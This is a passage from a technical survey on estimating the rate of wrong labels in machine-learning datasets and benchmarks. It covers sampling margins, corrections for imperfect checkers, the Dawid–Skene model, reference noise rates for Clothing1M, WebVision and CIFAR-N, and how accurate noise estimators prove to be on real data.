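$$0.10 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{400}}, \quad \text{or } 10\% \pm 2.9 \text{ points}.$$

The margin of error hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so 400 checks give about as precise an estimate for a million labels as for ten thousand. Halving the margin takes 1,600 checks.

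When the checkers find no errors, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. *VeRA* (2026), a paper on generating new versions of mathematics questions, reports an audit in which all 209 generated questions passed. If 1.4% of such questions were wrong, a sample of 209 would still contain no errors 5% of the time, so the audit shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.4%. Questions from the same family share a program that computes the answer, so they may share errors. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the limit to 2.0%. The same caution applies whenever one annotator or rule produced many of the labels in a sample.

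Flip rates need far more checks than the overall noise rate. Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow (2021), in *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data*, derive the error of a transition matrix that comes from checked examples. If $n_i$ of them truly belong to class $i$, the standard error of the entry $T_{ij}$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T_{ij}(1-T_{ij})}{n_i}}.$$

With 14 equally common classes, 400 checks leave about 29 examples per class. A flip rate of 38% has a margin of error of about 18 points at that size, although the margin for the overall rate is under five. Hedderich and colleagues find that collecting a fixed number of examples per class usually gives a more accurate matrix than sampling at random. Calculating the noise rate from such a sample requires weighting each class by its true share.

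### Correcting for imperfect checkers

Checkers make mistakes too. Let $m$ be the share of wrong labels that they miss and $f$ the share of correct labels that they wrongly reject. If the true noise rate is $\eta$, they reject a share $r = (1-m)\eta + f(1-\eta)$ of the sample, so

$$\eta = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}.$$

If reviewers miss 10% of label errors and reject 2% of correct labels, an observed error rate of 10% means a true rate of (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 9.1%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

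The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel in this example, but they don't when errors are rare. The same checkers would reject 2% of the labels in a perfectly labelled dataset, so an observed rate of 3% would mean a true rate of only 1.1%. The correction also widens the margin of error, from 2.9 to 3.3 points in the first example, even if $m$ and $f$ are known exactly. In practice, $m$ and $f$ are estimated by having experts recheck some of the labels. The experts have to recheck accepted labels as well as rejected ones, because the errors that the checkers missed are all among the accepted labels.

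### Several labels per example

Sometimes no checker is reliable enough to serve as the standard. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed in 1979 how to estimate each annotator's error rates from the labels alone. Their model gives every annotator a separate transition matrix and fits the matrices by expectation–maximisation:

1. Give each example a provisional class, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these classes to estimate that annotator's matrix, and count the classes to get their shares.
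3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability of each class for each example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, using the probabilities in place of the provisional classes.

In step 3, the probability that an example belongs to class $i$ is proportional to

$$p_i \prod_a T^{(a)}_{i\,l_a},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of class $i$, $T^{(a)}$ is the matrix of annotator $a$ and $l_a$ is the label that annotator gave. Suppose dogs and cats are equally common. Two annotators who err 30% of the time call an animal a cat, and one who errs 5% of the time calls it a dog. The weights are 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 for "dog" and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 for "cat", so the animal is a dog with a probability of 78%, against the majority vote. If the dataset's own label is "cat", this example adds 0.78 to the expected number of wrong labels. Dividing the total by the number of examples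 gives the noise rate.

The model assumes that annotators err independently, as does the proof that three labels per example are enough, so shared mistakes make its estimate too low. Suppose 10% of the photographs mislead every annotator in the same way, and on the rest each annotator errs independently 5% of the time. The true error rate is 14.5%, but the model treats the shared wrong answers as correct and estimates about 4.5%. Adding annotators who make the same mistakes increases the model's confidence without correcting the estimate.

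The relabelled CIFAR-10 gives an idea of how often this happens with simple pictures. Wei and colleagues report that all three workers gave the same label for 60.27% of images. All three matched the original label for 59.79%, based on the label set that picks a non-matching label whenever a worker gave one. For the difference of about 0.5%, or some 240 images, the workers unanimously contradicted the original label. Either all three made the same mistake or the original label is wrong, and we cannot tell which from their votes.

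### Building a dataset with a known noise rate

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, combined real labelling errors from the web with a noise rate they could set. They searched Google for images using the class names and existing images of Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Three to five workers judged whether each result matched its label, and the majority decided. The workers disagreed on only 11% of images. They made about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images, including images for a dataset of car models, and identified 54,400 wrongly labelled images for Mini-ImageNet.

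Red Mini-ImageNet has ten versions of its training set, with noise rates from 0% to 80%. In the 20% version, wrongly labelled web images replace 20% of the original images in each class, and the labels stay the same. This web noise is called "red" to distinguish it from "blue" synthetic noise. Researchers can use the ten versions to test whether an estimator's error grows or shrinks as the noise rate changes, which they cannot do with a single real dataset.

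The stated rates assume that all the original labels are correct. If 6% of them were wrong, the true rate in the version with 20% noise would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 24.8%. Web images rejected as mislabelled when their labels were correct would lower the true rate. Also, at most noise levels the correctly labelled images come mainly from ImageNet and the mislabelled ones from a web search, so an estimator might detect where an image came from instead of whether its label is wrong. Jiang and colleagues built another version entirely from web images and found that their conclusions about training still held, but they did not test noise-rate estimators on it.

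Many of the mislabelled images also belong to none of the 100 classes. Some results for "ladybug", for instance, show flies and other insects. None of the dataset's labels is correct for such an image, so a transition matrix between the 100 classes can't describe the error, but the noise rate is still well defined.

### Where the usual reference rates come from

**Clothing1M.** Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, built Clothing1M from sellers' pictures and text. A program gave a picture one of 14 class labels if its text contained keywords for only that class. Xiao and colleagues then corrected 72,409 labels by hand. Compared with the corrected labels, the program's labels were 61.54% accurate, which is the source of the 38.46% noise rate that later papers repeat.

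Not every corrected picture has both kinds of label. *CleanNet* (2017) matched the two sets and found about 32,000 pictures with both, while Hedderich and colleagues count 37,000. A random sample of either size would have a margin of error of only half a percentage point. But Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they chose the pictures or how many people checked each one, so the real uncertainty could be much larger.

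The single figure also hides large differences between classes. Pickler and colleagues counted 149 correct and 1,185 wrong labels in one class, a flip rate of 89%. This class is apparently sweaters, since in Xiao and colleagues' comparison only 11% of sweaters are labelled "sweater" and about 62% are labelled "knitwear". A sweater is a kind of knitwear, so whether the second label is wrong depends on how one defines the classes. Merging the two classes would reduce the overall noise rate to about 34%. Keeping them separate violates an assumption many estimators make, that the most likely label for each class is the correct one.

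Later papers treat the 38% as the established noise rate for all million labels. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) calls it the "known noise level" and uses it instead of the output of an estimator that had been inaccurate on this dataset. Hedderich and colleagues give 38% as the share of *correct* labels, which must be a mistake.

To build WebVision, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017, *WebVision Database*) gathered 2.4 million images by searching Google and Flickr for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They submitted 200 images per class, 200,000 in all, to Amazon Mechanical Turk, where three workers per image judged whether the label was correct. About 20% of the images got no "correct" votes, and 66% got two or three. The noise rate is 20% if all three workers must reject a label for it to count as an error, and 34% if two are enough. Later work, such as *Mitigating Noisy Supervision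 Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels*, repeats the 20% figure, but Wei and colleagues list no noise rate for WebVision.

With 200,000 images, the sampling error is about 0.2 points, far less than the 14-point difference between the two definitions. Both figures weight every class equally, although the dataset has from 300 to more than 10,000 images per class. The weighting matters because error rates vary widely between classes. Of the 200 images checked in each class, 199 passed the majority vote for "tractor" but only 24 for "lighter".

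Many experiments use only the first 50 classes of WebVision, known as mini-WebVision. Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, checked three random samples of 2,000 images from it by hand. On average, 70.3% of the images were labelled correctly, 5.3% belonged to a different one of the 50 classes, and 24.4% belonged to none of them. The noise rate is therefore about 30%, and more than four fifths of the errors are images from outside the 50 classes, which an ordinary transition matrix can't represent.

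The uncertainty is probably several percentage points, more than the margin of about 1.2 points expected from a sample of 6,000. The three samples had 1,441, 1,440 and 1,335 correct labels, and chance alone would produce a spread that wide far less than once in a thousand tries. The standard of judgement may have shifted between samples.

**CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.** Wei and colleagues created these datasets by having CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 relabelled. They compared all 50,000 new labels in each set with the originals, so the noise rates have no sampling error. They paid workers three cents for every ten CIFAR-10 images and rejected only workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern, so careless work remains in the data.

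The noisiest version of CIFAR-10N is partly artificial, since deliberately choosing a wrong label requires knowing the right one. The original labels may also contain errors. If a share $s$ of them is wrong, each stated noise rate can be off by at most $s$. This error is probably negligible for CIFAR-10 but may not be for CIFAR-100, where the audit described next found that at least 5.85% of the test labels were wrong. If the training labels were wrong at a similar rate, the true noise rate for the 100 classes, stated as 40.20%, would be between about 34% and 46%.

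### An audit of ten test sets

Checking a random sample is inefficient when errors are rare, since most of the effort goes into confirming correct labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, therefore used confident learning to flag suspicious labels and had people check only those. Five crowd workers saw each flagged example and chose the given label, the label the model predicted, both or neither. The given label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. It is unclear whether workers who chose "both" counted as agreeing.

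 The first reading must be the right one, because the published error counts include images for which most workers chose "both".

| Test set | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed wrong | Noise rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
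| ImageNet | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news (online posts) | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

Across the ten datasets, workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged labels they checked, and the average noise rate was at least 3.3%. The confirmed share ranged from 15% for MNIST to 90% for AudioSet, so the number of flags alone would have been a poor estimate of the noise rate.

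These rates are lower bounds because the calculation treats every unflagged label as correct. If a share $a$ of the labels is flagged, the full noise rate is

$$\eta = a\,w_{flagged} + (1-a)\,w_{unflagged},$$

where each $w$ is the share of wrong labels in that group. The audit measured the first term and left out the second. Strictly, the bound also requires that the workers did not reject many correct labels.

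For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also measured the error rate among unflagged images. Experts reviewed one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes, spending 13 times as long on each as the crowd workers had, and settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 16% of these labels wrong. Since 89% of ImageNet's images were unflagged, this adds 14 percentage points and raises the estimate from 6% to about 20%. Experts and crowd workers found almost the same share of errors among the flagged images, 41.4% and 42.2%, so the first estimate was low because it left out errors in unflagged images, not because the crowd workers checked poorly.

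Much of the increase depends on what counts as an error. For more than half of the unflagged images counted as mislabelled, the given label was right but another one also applied. Excluding such images from both groups reduces the estimate to about 9%.

### Benchmarks for language models

A benchmark for language models is usually a set of questions with an answer key, and a wrong answer in the key is a wrong label. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual review of 200 tasks chosen at random from the 1,534 in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The review found 68 faulty tasks, or 34.0%, with a margin of error of about 6.6 points. The sample resembled the full set in difficulty and in the databases it covered. Some faults may be in the question rather than the answer, so the share of wrong answers could be lower. When BIRD's maintainers updated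 the benchmark in November 2025, they changed only 21 of the 68 tasks.

Other benchmarks have far fewer errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate by Gema and colleagues (2025) that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors. It also cites an audit of fourteen Arabic benchmarks that removed at most 3.1% of the items from any one benchmark.

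Auditors often begin with the questions that strong models get wrong, because these are the most likely to have a wrong answer key. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited 152 such cases from three benchmarks and attributed 148 (97%) to errors in the benchmark or its grading and four to the model. That percentage is not an estimate of how many keys were wrong, because the cases were not a random sample and, on two of the benchmarks, the main problem was automatic graders that rejected right answers.

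### Language models as checkers

Language models can now do much of the checking. *From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 examined the answer keys of 612 medical questions. It answered each question before judging the key, and it did not see other models' answers. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined the 136 flagged questions and upheld 125 of the flags.

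The 125 questions are 20% of those audited, but that is not the benchmark's noise rate, because the 612 audited questions were not a random sample of the benchmark. The leading models disagreed on 445 of them, and all twelve models in the study missed another 107. The other 60 were drawn at random from the questions that all twelve answered correctly, and at most six of these had a flag that stood. The audit also relied on a model, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the results. If the checking model makes the same mistake as the models that disagree with the key, it will reject a correct answer. Mistakes shared among annotators cause a similar problem for the Dawid–Skene model.

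Human review of the flagged items catches false alarms of this kind, but it does not reveal the errors that the model missed. *SALUS* provides for both by testing its automated checker on the random sample of 200 tasks. This gives the checker's precision, the share of its flags that are right, and its recall, the share of all errors that it finds. The noise rate of the whole benchmark is then

$$\eta = \frac{\text{share flagged} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

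For example, if a checker flags 30% of tasks with a precision of 80% and a recall of 75%, the noise rate is 0.30 × 0.80 / 0.75 = 32%. With only 68 known errors in the sample, the recall would have a margin of error of about ten points, and that alone would put the noise rate anywhere from 28% to 37%. Precision also depends on how common errors are, so the precision measured on one benchmark does not apply to a cleaner one.

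## How accurate are the estimators on real noisy datasets?

Few published estimates for real label errors have a reference rate to compare against. The estimates that have one range from almost exactly right to about 30 percentage points off. In the table, the error is the estimate minus the reference rate.

| Dataset | Reference rate | Estimator | Estimate | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
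| Clothing1M | 38.5% | Garg and colleagues | 41% to 42% | +2.5 to +3.5 |
| Red Mini-ImageNet | 40% | Garg and colleagues | 38% to 48% | −2 to +8 |
| Red Mini-ImageNet | 60% | Garg and colleagues | 53% to 58% | −7 to −2 |
| Red Mini-ImageNet | 80% | Garg and colleagues | 69% to 74% | −11 to −6 |
| Mini-WebVision | 29.7% | Garg and colleagues | 43% to 44% | +13 to +14 |
| ImageNet | about 20%, or 9% on a narrower definition | Confident learning (share of labels flagged) | 11% | −9 or +2 |
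| CIFAR-100, original labels | at least 5.9% | Total variation, gradient | 1.6% | at least 4 too low |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | at least 5.9% | Total variation, table | 22.0% | at most 16 too high |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | 39.4% | Neighbour vote, early in training | 45.0% | +5.6 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest labels | 39.4% | Neighbour vote, late in training | 9.0% | −30.4 |

Most of these results come from the methods' own developers. Garg and colleagues tested their own estimator, and Zhang and colleagues tested their total variation method. Northcutt helped develop confident learning before leading the audit that produced the ImageNet figures. Developers choose the datasets and settings for their tests, so other users may get worse results.

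### Estimates made during training

Garg and colleagues' method, which updates the noise rate while the classifier trains, has the most results on real errors. The most informative results are on Red Mini-ImageNet, because its builders set the noise rate at several levels. Garg and colleagues combined their method with three training methods and shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels. The nine estimates were off by 5.4 points on average, compared with 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 with injected noise.

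The estimates rose with the true rate, but more slowly. Between the 40% and 80% versions of the dataset, the estimate rose by 34 points with DivideMix, 36 with InstanceGM, and only 21 with a variant of InstanceGM that starts from a network trained on the images without labels. At 80% noise, all three estimates were too low. One possible reason is that wrong images from the same web search often resemble each other, like the flies labelled "ladybug". A network can learn such errors as a pattern, which lowers their losses.

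The close match on Clothing1M is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Guessing 40% for every dataset would have come closer to the reference rate than any of the four estimates did. The reference rate is also uncertain, because Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they chose the images they checked.

Garg and colleagues give no reference noise rate for mini-WebVision, but Albert and colleagues checked labels from the same 50 classes by hand and found 29.7% wrong. The estimates are therefore 13 to 14 points too high. Estimates from four training methods agreed to within a point, so the methods probably share a bias. Hard but correctly labelled images could explain part of that bias.

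The comparison is complicated because 24.4% of the images in mini-WebVision belong to none of the 50 classes, while the method assumes that every image belongs to one. Garg (2025), a follow-up on both kinds of noise, describes the earlier method as estimating in-distribution noise, meaning wrong labels on images that do belong to one of the classes. Only 5.3% of mini-WebVision has errors of this kind, so by that definition the estimates are almost 40 percentage points too high.

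### Other estimates of the noise rate

In the audit of ten test sets, confident learning flagged 11% of ImageNet's labels. This is about right as an estimate of the noise rate if images with several valid labels count as correctly labelled, but far too low if they count as mislabelled.

The same audit, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, also reports some of the few results on non-image data. Confident learning flagged 5.2% of the IMDB film reviews, and workers confirmed errors in 2.9% of the whole set. For the online posts in 20news, the figures were 1.2% and 1.1%. The confirmed shares are lower bounds on the true rates.

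Zhang and colleagues treated the original CIFAR-100 labels as free of noise, but the audit found at least 5.85% of the test labels wrong. If the training labels are similar, the gradient version's estimate of 1.6% is too low. The table version's estimate of 22% is probably too high, since confident learning also flagged 22% of the test labels and workers confirmed only about a quarter of those flags.

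A more independent test also suggests that confident learning can flag too many labels. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods for detecting label errors on 17 datasets. On CIFAR-10 without injected noise, removing the labels that confident learning flagged reduced the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 74.3 to 46.0. Most labels in this test were correct, so the method probably discarded many correct ones, and a noise rate estimated from its flags would then be far too high. Goswami and colleagues did little tuning, and their classifiers were weak by current standards, so confident learning may do better with a stronger model.

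Li, Fan and colleagues' two neighbour-vote estimates differ so much because the network memorised wrong labels in between.

Failed estimates may often go unpublished. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* mentions only in an appendix that its estimator, LowBudgetAUM, was inaccurate on Clothing1M. LowBudgetAUM uses the margin between a network's score for the given label and its highest score for any other label.

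### An estimate of the whole matrix

Zhu and colleagues tested HOC, the estimator based on neighbours' labels, on human labels for CIFAR-10. They had collected these labels, one per image, in February 2020, before CIFAR-10N existed. They report an error of 0.097 for the matrix of the whole dataset. For 300 matrices, each describing a small region of the data, the average error was 0.110, with a standard deviation of 0.028.

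These figures measure error in the estimated matrix entries, not in the overall noise rate. For each class, Zhu and colleagues sum the absolute differences between the true and estimated entries, then average over the classes. The result is twice the matrix error used earlier, so 0.097 corresponds to 4.9 points and 0.110 to 5.5 points.

The matrix error still limits how wrong the noise rate can be. Each row adds up to one, so if the estimated chance of a correct label is two points too high, the other entries must be two points too low in total. The error in a class's flip rate is therefore at most half the sum of the row's absolute errors. Averaging this limit over ten equally common classes puts the estimated noise rate within 4.9 points of the true one. The error could be smaller, since overestimates for some classes can cancel underestimates for others.

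This is a good result if the labels were about as noisy as those in CIFAR-10N, where individual workers were wrong 17% to 18% of the time. Assuming no noise would then have given a matrix error of 17 to 18 points. But the result comes from the method's own authors and covers only one dataset.

The result for the regions is weaker evidence of HOC's local accuracy than it seems, because Zhu and colleagues mix each row of a regional matrix with the same row from the matrix for the whole dataset. The regional estimate's weight is the class's estimated share of the region. If trucks make up an estimated 5% of a region, 95% of the row for trucks comes from the matrix for the whole dataset.

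### Why there are so few comparisons

Most papers test their estimators on injected noise because the true matrix is then known. For example, *Multi-Class Classification from Noisy-Similarity-Labeled Data* (2020) deals with labels that indicate only whether two examples belong to the same class. Its main text shows the estimated matrices for injected noise, where the error can be calculated, and an appendix shows those for real noise.

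Injected noise is still common in recent work. *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* (2026) uses it for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It imitates instance-dependent noise by dividing the images into 50 groups and giving each group its own random matrix.

Missing clean labels are only part of the explanation. Wei and colleagues note that most images in Clothing1M, WebVision and Food-101 have no clean label, but a sample of images with checked labels is enough to test an estimate of the overall noise rate. In CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, every training image has both a human label and an original one.

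Suitable data also exist for text and tables. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* uses 19 such datasets with known noise rates. Their noisy labels come from simple rules, each of which either labels an example or leaves it unlabelled. Errors are most common where the rules disagree or cover few examples, so this noise is more realistic than random flips. The paper uses the datasets to test how well methods detect individual errors, but they could also be used to test estimates of the noise rate.

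Independent benchmarks often don't measure how accurately methods estimate the noise rate. Goswami and colleagues compared how well methods find wrong labels, and Pickler and colleagues gave the methods the true noise rate. Wei and colleagues used CIFAR-10N to test several methods that estimate a noise transition matrix, but ranked them by the accuracy of the final classifier.

### Why classifier accuracy is a poor test

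Classifier accuracy depends on much more than the estimated noise rate. With the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, T-Revision reached 80.48% and the smallest-simplex method 80.53%, while peer loss, which needs no noise rate or transition matrix, reached 82.00%. On Clothing1M, Zhu and colleagues report 73.39% for HOC and 73.24% for CORES², which also doesn't use a matrix. These figures can help in choosing a training method, but they don't show whether any of the estimated matrices were right.

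A more accurate classifier can come with a worse estimate of the noise rate. The table shows Garg and colleagues' results on Red Mini-ImageNet, with the estimated noise rate first and the classifier's accuracy in brackets.

| Training method | True rate 40% | True rate 60% | True rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 39% (50.70%) | 58% (45.11%) | 73% (37.44%) |
| InstanceGM | 38% (56.61%) | 55% (51.40%) | 74% (43.83%) |
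| InstanceGM, pretrained without labels | 48% (58.29%) | 53% (53.60%) | 69% (45.47%) |

At every noise level, the pretrained version had the highest classification accuracy and the least accurate estimate of the noise rate. Its higher classification accuracy came from better image features, which did not improve the estimate.

Some errors in the estimated noise rate have little effect on a classifier's decisions. If the noise is symmetric, correcting the loss with a rate of 10% instead of the true 20% changes the predicted probabilities but not the most likely class, so accuracy stays the same.

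A wrong rate can also improve classification accuracy. In Han and colleagues' test on MNIST, Co-teaching did best when the user overstated the noise rate. Developers who tuned an estimator for classification accuracy on such data would end up with one that overestimates the noise.

Goswami and colleagues found smaller differences between detection methods when comparing the classifiers trained on the cleaned data. On CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, the method that detected errors best raised the classifier's F1 score only from 63.2 to 63.4. Injected noise sometimes improved a classifier, perhaps because it prevented overfitting. On a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, a classifier trained without any cleaning scored 73.6 with the original labels and 77.7 with injected class-dependent noise.

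Classifier accuracy is still related to the quality of the estimate. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with injected noise, lower matrix error went with higher accuracy. A very poor matrix can also ruin a classifier, as forward correction's 6.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests. Accuracy can therefore reveal a very bad estimate, but it is a poor way to choose between reasonable ones.

### Is real noise class-conditional?

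Many estimators assume class-conditional noise. Wei and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10N in four steps:

1. They divided the images of each true class into five clusters, using features from a network trained on the original labels.
2. They counted how often workers gave each label within each cluster. Under class-conditional noise, all five clusters of deer should have roughly the same mix of labels.
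3. They generated artificial class-conditional noise with the same average matrix and measured how far its mix of labels was from the human one in each cluster.
4. To see how much variation to expect by chance, they clustered the images again and measured the distances between the two sets of results for the artificial noise.

They repeated this ten times with slightly altered images. A t-test showed that the two sets of distances differed (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶), so they rejected the assumption. They reached the same conclusion for CIFAR-100N.

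The p-value exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the ten repetitions reuse the same human labels and are not independent. It also doesn't measure how much the noise varies within a class, for which the effect on training is a better guide. Wei and colleagues trained networks on human labels and on artificial labels with the same matrix, so any consistent difference must come from which images had the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10N, an ordinary network was 4.4 to 9.0 points less accurate with the human labels, and forward correction was 4.3 to 7.1 points less accurate. On CIFAR-100N, the gap was 1.2 points for the ordinary network, and there was no gap for forward correction.

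The effect on estimates can be large. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of trucks and cars, and 30% of the photographs in each class are blurred. Labellers mislabel 2% of the sharp photographs and 40% of the blurred ones, so the noise rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 40% = 13.4%. Even with exact probabilities and no ambiguity about the true classes, estimators that assume class-conditional noise give too low a figure:

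- **Anchor points** give 2%, because the photographs with the highest predicted probabilities are all sharp. Methods that fit a triangle around the data also give 2%, since the most extreme probabilities are 2% and 98%.
- **Confident learning** gives 2% as well. The threshold for each class is 83%, but no blurred photograph has more than a 60% chance of either label. The method leaves out all the blurred photographs and assumes that they have as few errors as the sharp ones.
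- **HOC** gives 9.5% if each photograph's neighbours are equally blurred. It includes the blurred photographs, but it treats the labels as if every photograph had the same chance of an error.

Ambiguity has the opposite effect and raises the estimated noise rate, because these methods count it as noise. Blurred photographs are often ambiguous too, so the two errors can partly cancel. A method may therefore come close to the reference rate on one dataset by luck and miss it on another with a different mix of blurred and ambiguous images.

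Loss-based methods don't need class-conditional noise, but human errors cause problems for them too. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorise images more easily with human labels than with artificial ones, which they attribute to people making mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images. This memorisation lowers the estimated noise rate.

### Adding known noise

When a dataset has no reference noise rate, a researcher can choose an estimator by its results on other datasets. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) does this for a version of CIFAR-10 that came without a transition matrix, using the method with the lowest error on datasets whose matrices are known. This works only if the same method is also best on the new dataset, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the best method changed with the dataset and the type of noise.

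Another option is to add errors to the dataset itself and see whether the estimate rises by the right amount. If a share $\eta_0$ of the labels is already wrong, and the researcher changes a random share $a$ of all labels to a random other class, the new noise rate is

$$\eta_0 + a\left(1 - \frac{K}{K-1}\,\eta_0\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes. The rise is smaller than $a$ because some of the changed labels were already wrong, and a few of the changes happen to correct them. With ten classes and 20% existing noise, changing 30% of the labels raises the noise rate to 43%, not 50%.

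*Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (2021) compares seven estimators of the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach, on six image and text datasets. The Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, but theory predicts how it changes as noise increases. The paper therefore adds noise at a series of levels and compares the estimators by how well they follow the predicted change.

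This tests how an estimator responds to added errors, but it can't verify the estimate of the noise rate before they were added. The formula above holds for both the noise rate and the Bayes error measured on the labels, so an estimator that counts ambiguity as noise can pass the test perfectly.

The earlier example of two groups, in which 80% and 20% of the labels are "positive", shows how. An estimator based on anchor points gives a noise rate of 20%. If a researcher then flips 10% of the labels at random, the groups have 74% and 26% positive labels, and the estimate rises to 26%. The formula also gives 26% for a starting noise rate of 20%. But if all the original labels were correct, the true noise rate rose from 0% to 10%, and the estimates were 20 and 16 percentage points too high.

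Marks and colleagues applied the same kind of check to their class-wise autoencoders on nine image datasets. They estimated the noise in each dataset, added errors, and compared the new estimate with the sum of the first estimate and the added noise. This sum is accurate only when the original noise is low. With 20% original noise and 100 classes, the true rate rises by only about 0.8 points for each point of added noise, so even a perfect estimator would give results below the sum.

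They added symmetric noise, pair noise and "confidence-based" errors. To create the confidence-based errors, they trained a classifier on the original labels and replaced some labels with the wrong class to which it gave the highest probability. They explain that each confidence-based error raises the noise estimate less than a symmetric error does, because the affected images already lie near the border between classes.

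Human errors probably have the same effect. Marks and colleagues tested how well their method found individual errors, and the results were nearly identical for human and confidence-based errors. The estimator may therefore count only some of the human errors in a dataset, even if it responds correctly to symmetric noise. The human labels came from CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, so they could also be used to test the estimated noise rate directly.
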